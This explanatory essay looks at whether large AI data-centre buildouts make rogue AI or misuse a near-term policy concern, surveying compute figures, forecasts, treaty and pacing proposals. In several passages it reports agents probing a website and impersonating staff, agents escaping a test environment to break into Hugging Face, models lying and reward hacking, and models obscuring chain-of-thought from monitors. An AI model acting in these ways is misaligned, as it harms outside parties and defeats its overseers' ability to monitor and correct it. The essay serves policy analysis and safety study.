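# Do large AI compute buildouts make rogue or malicious AI a near-term policy concern?

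## What is being built, and what the question means

The AI compute buildout is the construction, mostly since 2024, of very large data centres for training and running artificial intelligence. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet (the parent of Google) pay for much of it. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers of AI models, own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from other companies. Some people expect the buildout to bring sooner the point at which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can easily stop them, or to give criminals and hostile states abilities they now lack. Others think these dangers are remote, or that they have little to do with the amount of computing power.

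### Compute and its units

Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI systems, and the chips that supply it. The chips are specialised and cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* ranks them as the most important physical input to AI. (Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, and most public figures on the buildout come from it.)

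Developers use compute for training and inference. In training, they produce a model by gradually adjusting its parameters, the many billions of numbers that determine its output, as it processes enormous quantities of text or attempts practice tasks. In inference, they run the finished model to answer a question or carry out a job. Training compute affects how capable a model can become, and inference compute limits how many copies of it can work at once and how long each can reason. A company can use much the same hardware for both. OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 for inference and the other half for research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

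The basic unit of computation is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as multiplying two numbers. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or 21 followed by 24 zeros.

Data centres use different makes of chip, so analysts convert them all into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit suits training better than inference, where memory and the links between chips also matter a good deal. For that reason, Epoch AI's *Our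 latest work* lists a separate index for inference hardware.

Gigawatts measure the electricity a site can draw. One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, and the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Power figures usually refer to "IT power", the capacity that serves the computing hardware. Cooling and other overheads add 20–50%. Outsiders can estimate a site's power from satellite images of its cooling equipment. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, Epoch AI estimates that about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

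### The size of the buildout

On 21 January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a new company that would build data centres for OpenAI in the United States. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) put the planned investment at $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion "immediately". SoftBank took financial responsibility and OpenAI operational responsibility, and Oracle and the Emirati investor MGX also invested. A later OpenAI update described the commitment as ten gigawatts of capacity and reported that more than five gigawatts were already under development, enough for over two million chips.

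Disagreement over what this meant began within a day. In *OpenAI's Stargate may be tech's biggest gamble ever*, Goldman (2025) set out the promoters' case, which was American leadership over China and 100,000 jobs, along with two different objections. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expected a massive overinvestment in a technology that would disappoint. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, feared that AI would change the world so profoundly that it threatened humanity.

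Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta now spend more in one year than Stargate promised over four years. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined capital expenditure (spending on long-lasting buildings and equipment) at over $210 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. For the whole year, the companies have told investors to expect $720–740 billion: about $220 billion from Amazon, $195–205 billion from Alphabet, $170 billion from Microsoft and $135–145 billion from Meta. That total is nearly three times the level of two years ago (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*). It somewhat overstates AI spending because it includes other investments, such as Amazon's warehouses. Amazon's cloud arm accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in the third quarter.

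Investors have started to worry. Alphabet lost $500 billion of market value in one day after its October results, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). But Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in the same week that demand still exceeded supply.

The table lists the five largest known sites by compute, based on estimates that Epoch AI published in November 2026. The last column shows compute divided by power.

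| Site | Chip owner | Main users | H100-equivalents | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 | 1,240 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 | 790 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 770,000 | 676 | 1,140 |
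| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 | 1,210 |

Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI and now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. It alone has about 85% as much compute as OpenAI was using worldwide at the end of 2025. The last column shows why gigawatts are only a rough guide to compute: New Carlisle draws more power than Abilene but delivers a fifth less compute. Chinese hardware delivers even less compute per megawatt. According to figures in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia supplies about 81,000 H100-equivalents from 170 megawatts, or about 480 per megawatt.

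Larger sites are under construction. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* projects that Meta's Hyperion will reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, two and a half times the present size of Colossus 2. Hyperion's projected power is only about a third higher than Colossus 2's, so the forecast depends on Meta filling the site with newer and more efficient chips.

These giant sites hold a modest share of all AI compute. The 99 sites in Epoch's database have a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, or 20.4 gigawatts with overheads, while New York City's demand peaks at 11 gigawatts. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers used less than half of the AI compute in operation. The rest went to smaller developers and to uses such as recommending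 videos and advertisements or running models that anyone can download.

### From a building to a training run

A chip count alone is weak evidence of what someone could train with those chips. Converting one to the other takes a four-step multiplication, and two of the factors are assumptions.

1. Take the speed of one chip. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* rates the H100 at about 15,800 on a scale that multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number. Dividing by 16, for the 16-bit numbers long standard in training, gives about 990 trillion, or roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.
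2. Multiply by the number of chips. At 1.5 million H100-equivalents, Colossus 2 has a peak speed of 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP per second.
3. Allow for idle time. Chips in a large run spend much of it waiting for data or for one another, so assume that they achieve 35% of their peak. That leaves about 5.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second.
4. Multiply by the length of the run. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, and the total comes to roughly 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

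xAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run with a public estimate, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Colossus 2 could do eight times as much in a quarter. At that speed, it could repeat Grok 4's training in eleven days and GPT-4's in eleven hours. The same calculation for Hyperion gives about 10²⁸ FLOP, twenty times as much as Grok 4's training.

The weaker part of the eightfold comparison is the claim that Grok 4 is the largest training run, since bigger runs have probably happened already. Developers now disclose little about their training runs. Where details are missing, Epoch often infers compute from a model's test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when the institute checked it against known cases. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos 5, and Colossus 2 could support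 a run three times that size. The factor of eight could also be too low, because the major labs now do much of their training with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles twice as fast. On that basis, the site's total could approach 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The larger correction is that no site spends all its capacity on one run. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, three companies share that site, and two of them, SpaceXAI and Anthropic, are direct competitors. Even a developer with a site to itself would have customers to serve and experiments to run. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas explains that a lab wants to be sure its methods are right before it commits a large sum to one long run. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to such experiments rather than to final training runs. Suppose a single lab had all of Colossus 2, gave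 half of it to inference, and spent less than half of the remainder on a final run. That run would get under a quarter of the site, or at most about 10²⁷ FLOP in ninety days. This is about twice the compute used to train Grok 4, compared with eight times if the run used the whole site.

So 4 × 10²⁷ is better read as what the site could do if its owner used it only for the final run. Capacity not used for that run still matters to the dispute, because it lets a developer test new methods quickly and run many copies of a model at once.

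### Rogue AI and misuse

Two dangers come up in arguments about the buildout. A rogue AI is a system that pursues ends no human authorised, whatever the cause. Misuse is when people deliberately use an AI system to do harm, and "malicious AI" here means a system that someone uses or builds for that purpose.

In October 2026, for example, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser) probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff. Epoch AI reported that this happened during an outside company's alignment evaluation, a test of whether models behave as intended, and that the agents got no private data. The agents were rogue in the sense above if nobody had told them to attack an outside website, but the same actions would have been misuse if a thief had instructed them to break into it.

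The distinction matters because rogue AI and misuse need different remedies. When a system goes rogue, the fault lies in the model or its supervision, and the developer has to correct one or the other. When someone misuses a model, it may be working as designed, so the remedy is to limit who can use it and for what, or to strengthen the targets' defenses. Some cases involve both. For example, a person might tell an agent to copy itself from machine to machine and then find that it no longer responds to commands.

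Loss of control is a stronger term than rogue AI. It means AI systems act against their operators' intentions and the operators cannot readily stop or correct them. An agent that attacks a website until an engineer shuts it down has gone rogue, but the engineer is still in control.

### Three meanings of "near-term"

People who disagree about whether these dangers are a near-term policy concern often have different claims in mind. There are at least three such claims, and a person can consistently accept one and reject the others.

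The simplest meaning is that the harm is already occurring. Records of incidents can test this if we consider how severe the incidents were and what part the buildout played in them. A few agents trying to break into a research institute's website would not by themselves justify much legislation. And a model that causes trouble in 2026 may have been trained on a fraction of the compute now being installed, so its behaviour would be good evidence that AI is hazardous today but rather poor evidence that a site the size of Hyperion makes it more so.

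A harm that is years away can also be "near-term" if the remedy would take longer to prepare than the harm would take to arrive. Suppose a dangerous ability appeared in the first models trained at Hyperion, early in 2028, a little over a year from now. An inspection system that took three years to legislate, staff and equip would be ready well over a year too late unless work on it had already begun. A company's rule about its own models could wait, because the company could adopt it in a month. Whether a harm that is years away requires action now therefore depends on how long the remedy takes to prepare. In practice nobody knows when the harm would arrive, so the decision depends on how likely it is to arrive before the remedy is ready, how bad it would be, and how much money and effort would be wasted if it never came. Someone who saw a one in ten chance of the harm arriving first might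 still want to start preparing now.

The last meaning concerns decisions that will be hard to reverse, however distant their effects. The buildout looks like an obvious case. Alphabet told investors in October that about 65% of its recent infrastructure spending went on servers and networking equipment, which have useful lives of around six years, and the other 35% on data centres, which have useful lives of seven to forty years. Fitzgerald also quotes Alphabet's future purchase commitments of $924 billion, plus another $152 billion in leases that had yet to begin and other obligations.

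But these sums pay for buildings, power connections and chips, and owners can change how they use them quite fast. xAI opened Colossus 1 in 2024 to train its own models, and by May 2026 it had agreed to rent the entire site to Anthropic. A government's approval of a data centre does not settle which models will run in it or under what rules. Some other decisions are harder to reverse than construction. A developer that publishes a model's parameters cannot recall the copies people download, and a country that rejects a large site may find that the investor has built it elsewhere.

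## The case that the buildout makes loss of control urgent

People who think the buildout makes loss of control urgent disagree about dates, remedies and how bad the outcome would be. Most of them would still accept something close to this argument:

1. More compute makes AI systems more capable.
2. Capability is growing faster than the ability to align these systems (to make them pursue the ends their developers intend) or to monitor what they do.
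3. Within a few years, the new sites will train and run much stronger systems than today's.
4. Laws and treaties that could restrain such systems take at least that long to prepare.
5. Governments must therefore act before the sites are in use.

The claim that compute raises capability would hold in any decade, so it doesn't depend on what "near-term" means. The claim about alignment and monitoring relies on problems that are already occurring, because today's models are the only ones anyone can examine. Together, the claims about new sites and slow lawmaking imply that a future harm is a near-term concern, because a remedy takes time to put in place. The conclusion also relies on that timing, and many advocates add that training a dangerous model is hard to reverse.

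Some of this case is fairly well supported. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* reports that once scaling begins to improve models' performance on a task, further scaling tends to improve it predictably. OpenAI's internal forecast is that its data centre capacity will rise from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Compute grows faster than power because newer chips do more computation per watt. Forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each reach 5–6 gigawatts by the end of 2026 imply about four times as much compute as a year earlier.

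The claim about slow lawmaking is harder to generalise. A minister can sometimes issue an order under existing powers within days. A treaty between rivals needs negotiators, inspectors and ways of checking compliance that both sides trust. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). Its *Summary* (2026) outlines a route to such a treaty. The United States and China would begin by tracking their own chips and funding research on verification. Later they would warn each other of major training runs, and they would negotiate limits only after that. These steps seem likely to take at least several years, so the premise that lawmaking is slow is much stronger for treaties than for national rules.

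### From "Situational Awareness" to "AI 2027"

Leopold Aschenbrenner published an early full version of the argument in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays. He had spent the previous year at OpenAI researching how to control superhuman systems. He was also an investor in AI, as Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) pointed out.

Aschenbrenner forecast AI progress by extending trend lines. In the chapter summaries that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) reproduces, training compute grows roughly threefold a year. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute yields, grows at the same rate, for a combined gain of about tenfold a year. Four years of progress had taken OpenAI's models from the level of a preschooler (GPT-2) to that of a smart high-schooler (GPT-4). He argued that another jump of that size by 2027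 would plausibly bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across intellectual work. Hundreds of millions of copies could then take over AI research and make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

He did not conclude that anyone should stop. He expected superintelligence to become America's most important defence project, and his most immediate fear was that China would steal the key discoveries. So people who believe that ever larger data centres will soon produce systems we may not control could equally decide to race or to halt.

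*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) turned the trend lines into a dated story with two endings. In one, the race continues and humans lose control. In the other, the leading developer slows down. In the scenario's compute forecast, co-author Romeo Dean expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, to 100 million H100-equivalents. The leading company's share would rise about fourfold, so its own compute would grow about fortyfold and draw about 10 gigawatts by the end of the period.

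That forecast has held up well so far. It predicted a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then. OpenAI's plans for 2027 are also in line with the forecast's 10 gigawatts.

The forecast of how the leading company would use this compute is more speculative. Dean forecasts that it would devote 35% to experiments run by automated researchers, 20% to generating training data, and only 6% to running a million superintelligent copies at fifty times human thinking speed. In this scenario, the buildout matters more for the experiments it lets automated researchers run than for any single giant training run. But as AI 2027 acknowledges, these figures depend heavily on the scenario's rapid progress, so they are poor evidence that such progress will happen.

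The title also led many readers to take 2027 as a firm prediction. When they published, the authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds of AGI, were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, another co-author, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story's timeline had been close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

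Since then their dates have moved back and forth. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" (AI so useful that an AI developer would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding) had slipped to late 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised that figure to 75%. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought Kokotajlo's median forward to mid-2028.

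The largest change came on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. The term means that a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human team without AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this even odds of happening before 2029. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

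Their main reason was a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. This reason relies heavily on one rough estimate about one company. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues also have not yet worked out why their own model gave such an acceleration less than a 4% chance.

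Under the revised dates, a superhuman researcher would arrive in 2027, before Meta is due to finish Hyperion. If those dates are right, the case for acting now is stronger, but much of the danger comes from sites that are already running rather than from those still being built.

### A ban, a slowdown or the means to stop

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI take the bleakest view. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that if anyone built superintelligence with methods even remotely like today's, it would cause human extinction. Someone who accepts this does not need a precise forecast of when superintelligence will arrive, because building it would be equally fatal in 2028 or 2040.

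Their colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team rely on a weaker premise. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, potentially for decades. The team has drafted a treaty for the United States and China to lead. The table shows the treaty's limits on training and how long two sets of chips would take to reach them at 35% of their peak speed.

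| Training compute (FLOP) | Rule above this level | Time on 16 H100s | Time on all of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Training needs approval and monitoring | 3 weeks | 19 seconds |
| 10²³ | No post-training (further training of an existing model) | 7 months | 3 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | No training | 5.7 years | 31 minutes |

These are severe limits. Even GPT-4 took about twenty times as much compute as the treaty would allow. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new frontier model.

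The 16 H100s in the table are the treaty's limit on private hardware. Anyone with a larger cluster, worth roughly $500,000 or more at 2025 prices, would have to move it to a monitored facility. The limit is 16 because that many chips would need nearly six years to reach the amount of training compute that the treaty bans outright. But they could pass the level that requires approval in three weeks, so for small runs the treaty would depend on honest reporting and informants.

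The draft also restricts research, since better methods would otherwise make the limits on compute ineffective. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After three years at that rate, a permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what had previously taken 2.7 × 10²⁵, more than GPT-4's total. Governments could respond to a forbidden project with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyber or military attacks on the facility. A country would have to give twelve months' notice before leaving the treaty.

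Scher and colleagues argue against waiting until the danger is clearer, because nobody can predict how much training will produce a dangerous ability. They also argue that once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to police the running of models as well as their training, which would be far more intrusive. They add that delay lets chips spread and gives states time to build secret sites. This last point is a weaker objection to the present buildout than it looks, because the giant sites are the easiest to find and most of the world's AI chips are elsewhere.

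The idea of a compute cap is older than this treaty. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a worldwide ban on developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of compute. Andrea Miotti later founded ControlAI, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. ControlAI has since endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as have the campaign group Pause AI, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

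The best-known demand for a ban is a one-sentence statement published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. It called for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported it. TechCentral.ie's *Experts call for a halt to the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025) counted more than 850 early signers, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) noted that Prince Harry and Steve Bannon also signed. The total later reached tens of thousands.

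In 2023, Bengio put the chance that AI turns out catastrophically at 20%, but his signature does not commit him to MIRI's numbers. The statement mentions neither compute nor a date, so a person could sign it while thinking superintelligence is decades away and data centres are irrelevant. In a later version of their paper, Scher and colleagues present the treaty as one form the prohibition could take.

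Other people who fear loss of control want a slowdown. Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a campaign by popular video creators, calls for one through international agreements. Lifland and colleagues would like an industry-wide pause, or if that fails a substantially slower pace, and then a treaty. World leaders at the United Nations called for pacing in September 2026. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the call but asked for practical solutions to match the urgency.

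A more modest demand is for the ability to stop. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that several members of Congress have introduced bills that would require "kill switches", or emergency shutdown mechanisms, for advanced systems. It describes these separately from Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence. The early steps on MIRI's route to a treaty, such as tracking chips and developing verification, would also help a government that does not currently intend to halt anything.

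It is much easier to argue for having the means to stop than for a ban, because the argument requires only that a halt might one day be necessary and would take time to prepare. Someone who wants a ban has to believe that superintelligence would be unacceptably dangerous for as long as the ban lasts. MIRI doubts the more modest proposal on practical grounds. If nobody can tell in advance which training run will be dangerous, a government that is able to order a halt may not know when to do so.

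### From "more capable" to "uncontrollable"

The weakest step in the argument is from capability to loss of control. Chess programs have been better than any human player for about two decades, but people can still shut them down. Greater capability would lead to loss of control only if AI systems behaved badly in ways that developers could not detect, and then prevented people from correcting them.

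Aschenbrenner explains how this might happen in his chapter *IIIc. Superalignment*. Developers steer their models partly by having people rate the models' answers, then training the models to produce more of what the raters like. If a model wrote a million lines of code in a programming language it had invented, a rater could not tell whether the code contained a hidden way in for attackers, and so could not penalise the model for including one. Developers will also train models by trial and error on long tasks, such as running a business, in which lying and fraud sometimes help them succeed. Aschenbrenner also expects armed forces and other critical institutions to depend on AI within a few years, which would make a misbehaving system hard to switch off.

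Yet he thinks the problem is solvable, and some of his reasons are good. Checking work is usually easier than producing it, and an AI assistant can point a human reviewer to a suspicious line. Good behaviour on easy tasks that people can check may carry over to harder tasks that they cannot. He and his colleagues at OpenAI tested a version of this by having a small model supervise a larger one, and the larger model made up part of the gap between them. Systems slightly better than humans could then help to align their successors.

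Aschenbrenner worries that if AI goes from roughly human level to vastly superhuman in under a year, developers will have little time to find failures while they are still small, and the first serious one might be a catastrophe. The urgency of the argument therefore depends on how quickly AI can speed up AI research. If progress is gradual, his own account gives some reason to expect that methods of control will keep up.

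MIRI responds that handing alignment research to AI would be a gamble at any speed. Scher and colleagues argue that the first human-level systems may be too weak to solve alignment, while systems strong enough to solve it may already be too dangerous to trust. They also point out that developers have failed at much easier tasks. Users can still trick leading models into giving forbidden answers, and models still lie to users and engage in reward hacking (earning a high score by completing a task in an unintended way).

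Some of these failures are better evidence than others. When a user tricks a model, the model is following the wrong person's instructions, which is misuse rather than loss of control. Lying and reward hacking are more relevant because they persist despite developers' best efforts to remove them. Even so, a model that cheats on a coding task is still far from being able to resist shutdown.

Some AI developers share this worry. Giella reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, finds it hard to imagine humans keeping control of AI that improves itself without any constraint. His view is a reason to constrain self-improvement, but it doesn't establish whether developers could control a system that improved under supervision.

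Advocates do not think they have to settle this. Regulators of nuclear power and other industries insist on strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely than 10% and would kill far fewer people. But the 10% figure is contested. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task, so most respondents put it lower. Someone who thought the chance was 1% would still have good reason to fund verification research and a way to halt large training runs, but would find it much harder to justify stopping frontier AI for decades.

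## The case for building on while pacing development

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both think AI could soon escape human control, but neither wants to stop building it. They want developers and governments to pace development, limiting its speed so that safeguards can keep up. Under Amodei's proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), training would continue, but each developer would take enough time to align and safeguard its models, and outside evaluators would check that it had.

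Two developments persuaded Amodei that this was necessary. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He worries that within 6–12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Someone who shares that worry could still want more data centres. The usual reasons are that rivals would build them anyway, and that defence and safety research need compute too.

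### Why they would keep building

Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that, over several years, AI grows more intelligent as developers scale it to larger computers, and that better algorithms tend to come from people with access to more compute. From about 2017, OpenAI sought much more compute than it had planned, because its leaders saw no other way to stay at the frontier and influence how AI affected the world. So Pachocki accepts that more compute brings the danger closer, but he also thinks a cautious developer without it would have little say in what happens.

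Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes that careful developers can make it safe. He also thinks that a leading company can improve its rivals' behaviour. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for the company in front, and that being in front also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better standards, and that even Anthropic's own standards are far too low.

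The argument about rival states depends more directly on data centres. In a policy paper, Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models and argues that democracies must keep their lead in it. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports the paper's projection that Huawei's chips will supply about 4% as much compute as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If democracies stopped building data centres, they would give up their largest advantage.

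But a large lead in chips has produced only a small lead in models. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic attributes this partly to Chinese developers smuggling in chips and using American compute in foreign data centres. If that is right, stricter export controls might protect the lead better than building another site in Texas. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate on Anthropic's behalf, made access to chips and chipmaking tools his central point for the same reason.

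Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is defence. AI systems are becoming superhuman at breaking into computers, and he thinks there is only a narrow window in which to secure critical systems with the best models available. He expects that defenders will later need AI that can stop rogue agents in real time. Much of this work is inference. A company with enough chips can use an existing model to search a power grid's software for flaws. Defence is therefore a better reason to build data centres than to train new models quickly, at least until attackers have better models.

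Safety research also needs capable models to study. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone in a sophisticated way. He compares studying alignment in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are much better subjects, and he believes an extra year or two with them could greatly reduce the risk.

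Pachocki adds that progress in alignment has often come from general progress in AI. One of his examples is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise this reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. But he reports that OpenAI can rely on the method less and less. Newer models mix their reasoning with messages that trainers have to supervise, are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down. AI progress is now weakening a safety method it made possible, which is a reason to spend longer on current models before training stronger ones.

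### Why nobody wants to slow down alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' problem as a prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle from game theory. Suppose companies A and B must each choose to pace development or race. Each would rather that both paced than that both raced, but each does best if it races while the other paces. The table shows A's scores, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). B's scores mirror them.

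| A's choice | B's choice | A's score without verification | A's average score if inspectors catch 75% of secret racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Pace | 3 | 3 |
| Race | Pace | 4 | 2.5 |
| Pace | Race | 1 | 1.75 |
| Race | Race | 2 | 2 |

Without verification, A does better by racing, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B paces, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and each gets 2, when each could have had 3 if both had paced. Promises don't help, because neither company can tell whether the other is keeping its word.

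Now suppose inspectors catch secret racing three-quarters of the time, early enough for the other company to start racing too. A company that cheats gets 4 a quarter of the time and 2 the rest of the time. That averages 2.5, less than the 3 it would get by keeping the agreement. With these scores, verification deters cheating as long as inspectors catch it more than half the time.

Even then, A should race if it expects B to race, because 2 is better than 1.75. Verification makes an agreement stable once both companies have joined, but someone has to get them to join at the same time. That helps explain why companies turn to governments. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they want neutral, government-backed guidance for checking whether a slowdown is really happening and holding everyone to the same rules at once.

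The more racing alone is worth, the more cheats inspectors have to catch. If it were worth 10 instead of 4, they would have to catch more than seven in eight. This is a serious problem for building on while pacing, because a company with more data centres could gain a larger lead before inspectors noticed, and it could move chips from serving customers to training fairly quickly. Each new site therefore makes effective verification more important.

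The table also assumes that the winner could control what it built, so the dilemma is real only for companies that think they might win safely. MIRI expects superintelligence to kill everyone no matter who builds it, so it would give racing alone the lowest score, which would leave no reason to race. Pachocki comes close to this view when he calls racing forward at all costs absurd.

The threat of sabotage could also restrain a racer, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. If one state seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals could sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, if those failed, by bombing its data centres. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine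 of mutual assured destruction. In the table, this threat lowers the score for racing alone.

They do not want the United States to stop building in the meantime. CAIS AF, the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, has urged the White House to adopt all three parts of their strategy: deterrence, nonproliferation (which includes securing the supply of AI chips) and competitiveness. But deterrence, like an agreement, depends on good information. A state would have to know how close its rival was, and if it misjudged a commercial data centre, it might start a war needlessly.

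### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Their one request is that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

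The signatories do not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause but wanted to be able to slow down later. They also propose no limit on compute or data centres, so a signatory could support both the statement and the entire buildout. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, combines the two by recommending that Congress make sure companies can build data centres in America and that the government prepare verification measures with China.

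The launch-day copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of these signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Amodei and Pachocki signed, as did the chief scientist of Meta AI and Google's head of AI safety and alignment. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories by 2 August, including Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. Earlier in July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had separately proposed that a standards body test new models before their general release, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026).

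OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape its wording. But most of their employees did not sign. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count, based on LinkedIn headcounts, in which about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's signed. The list is good evidence of what many senior researchers think, but it isn't a representative sample of the industry.

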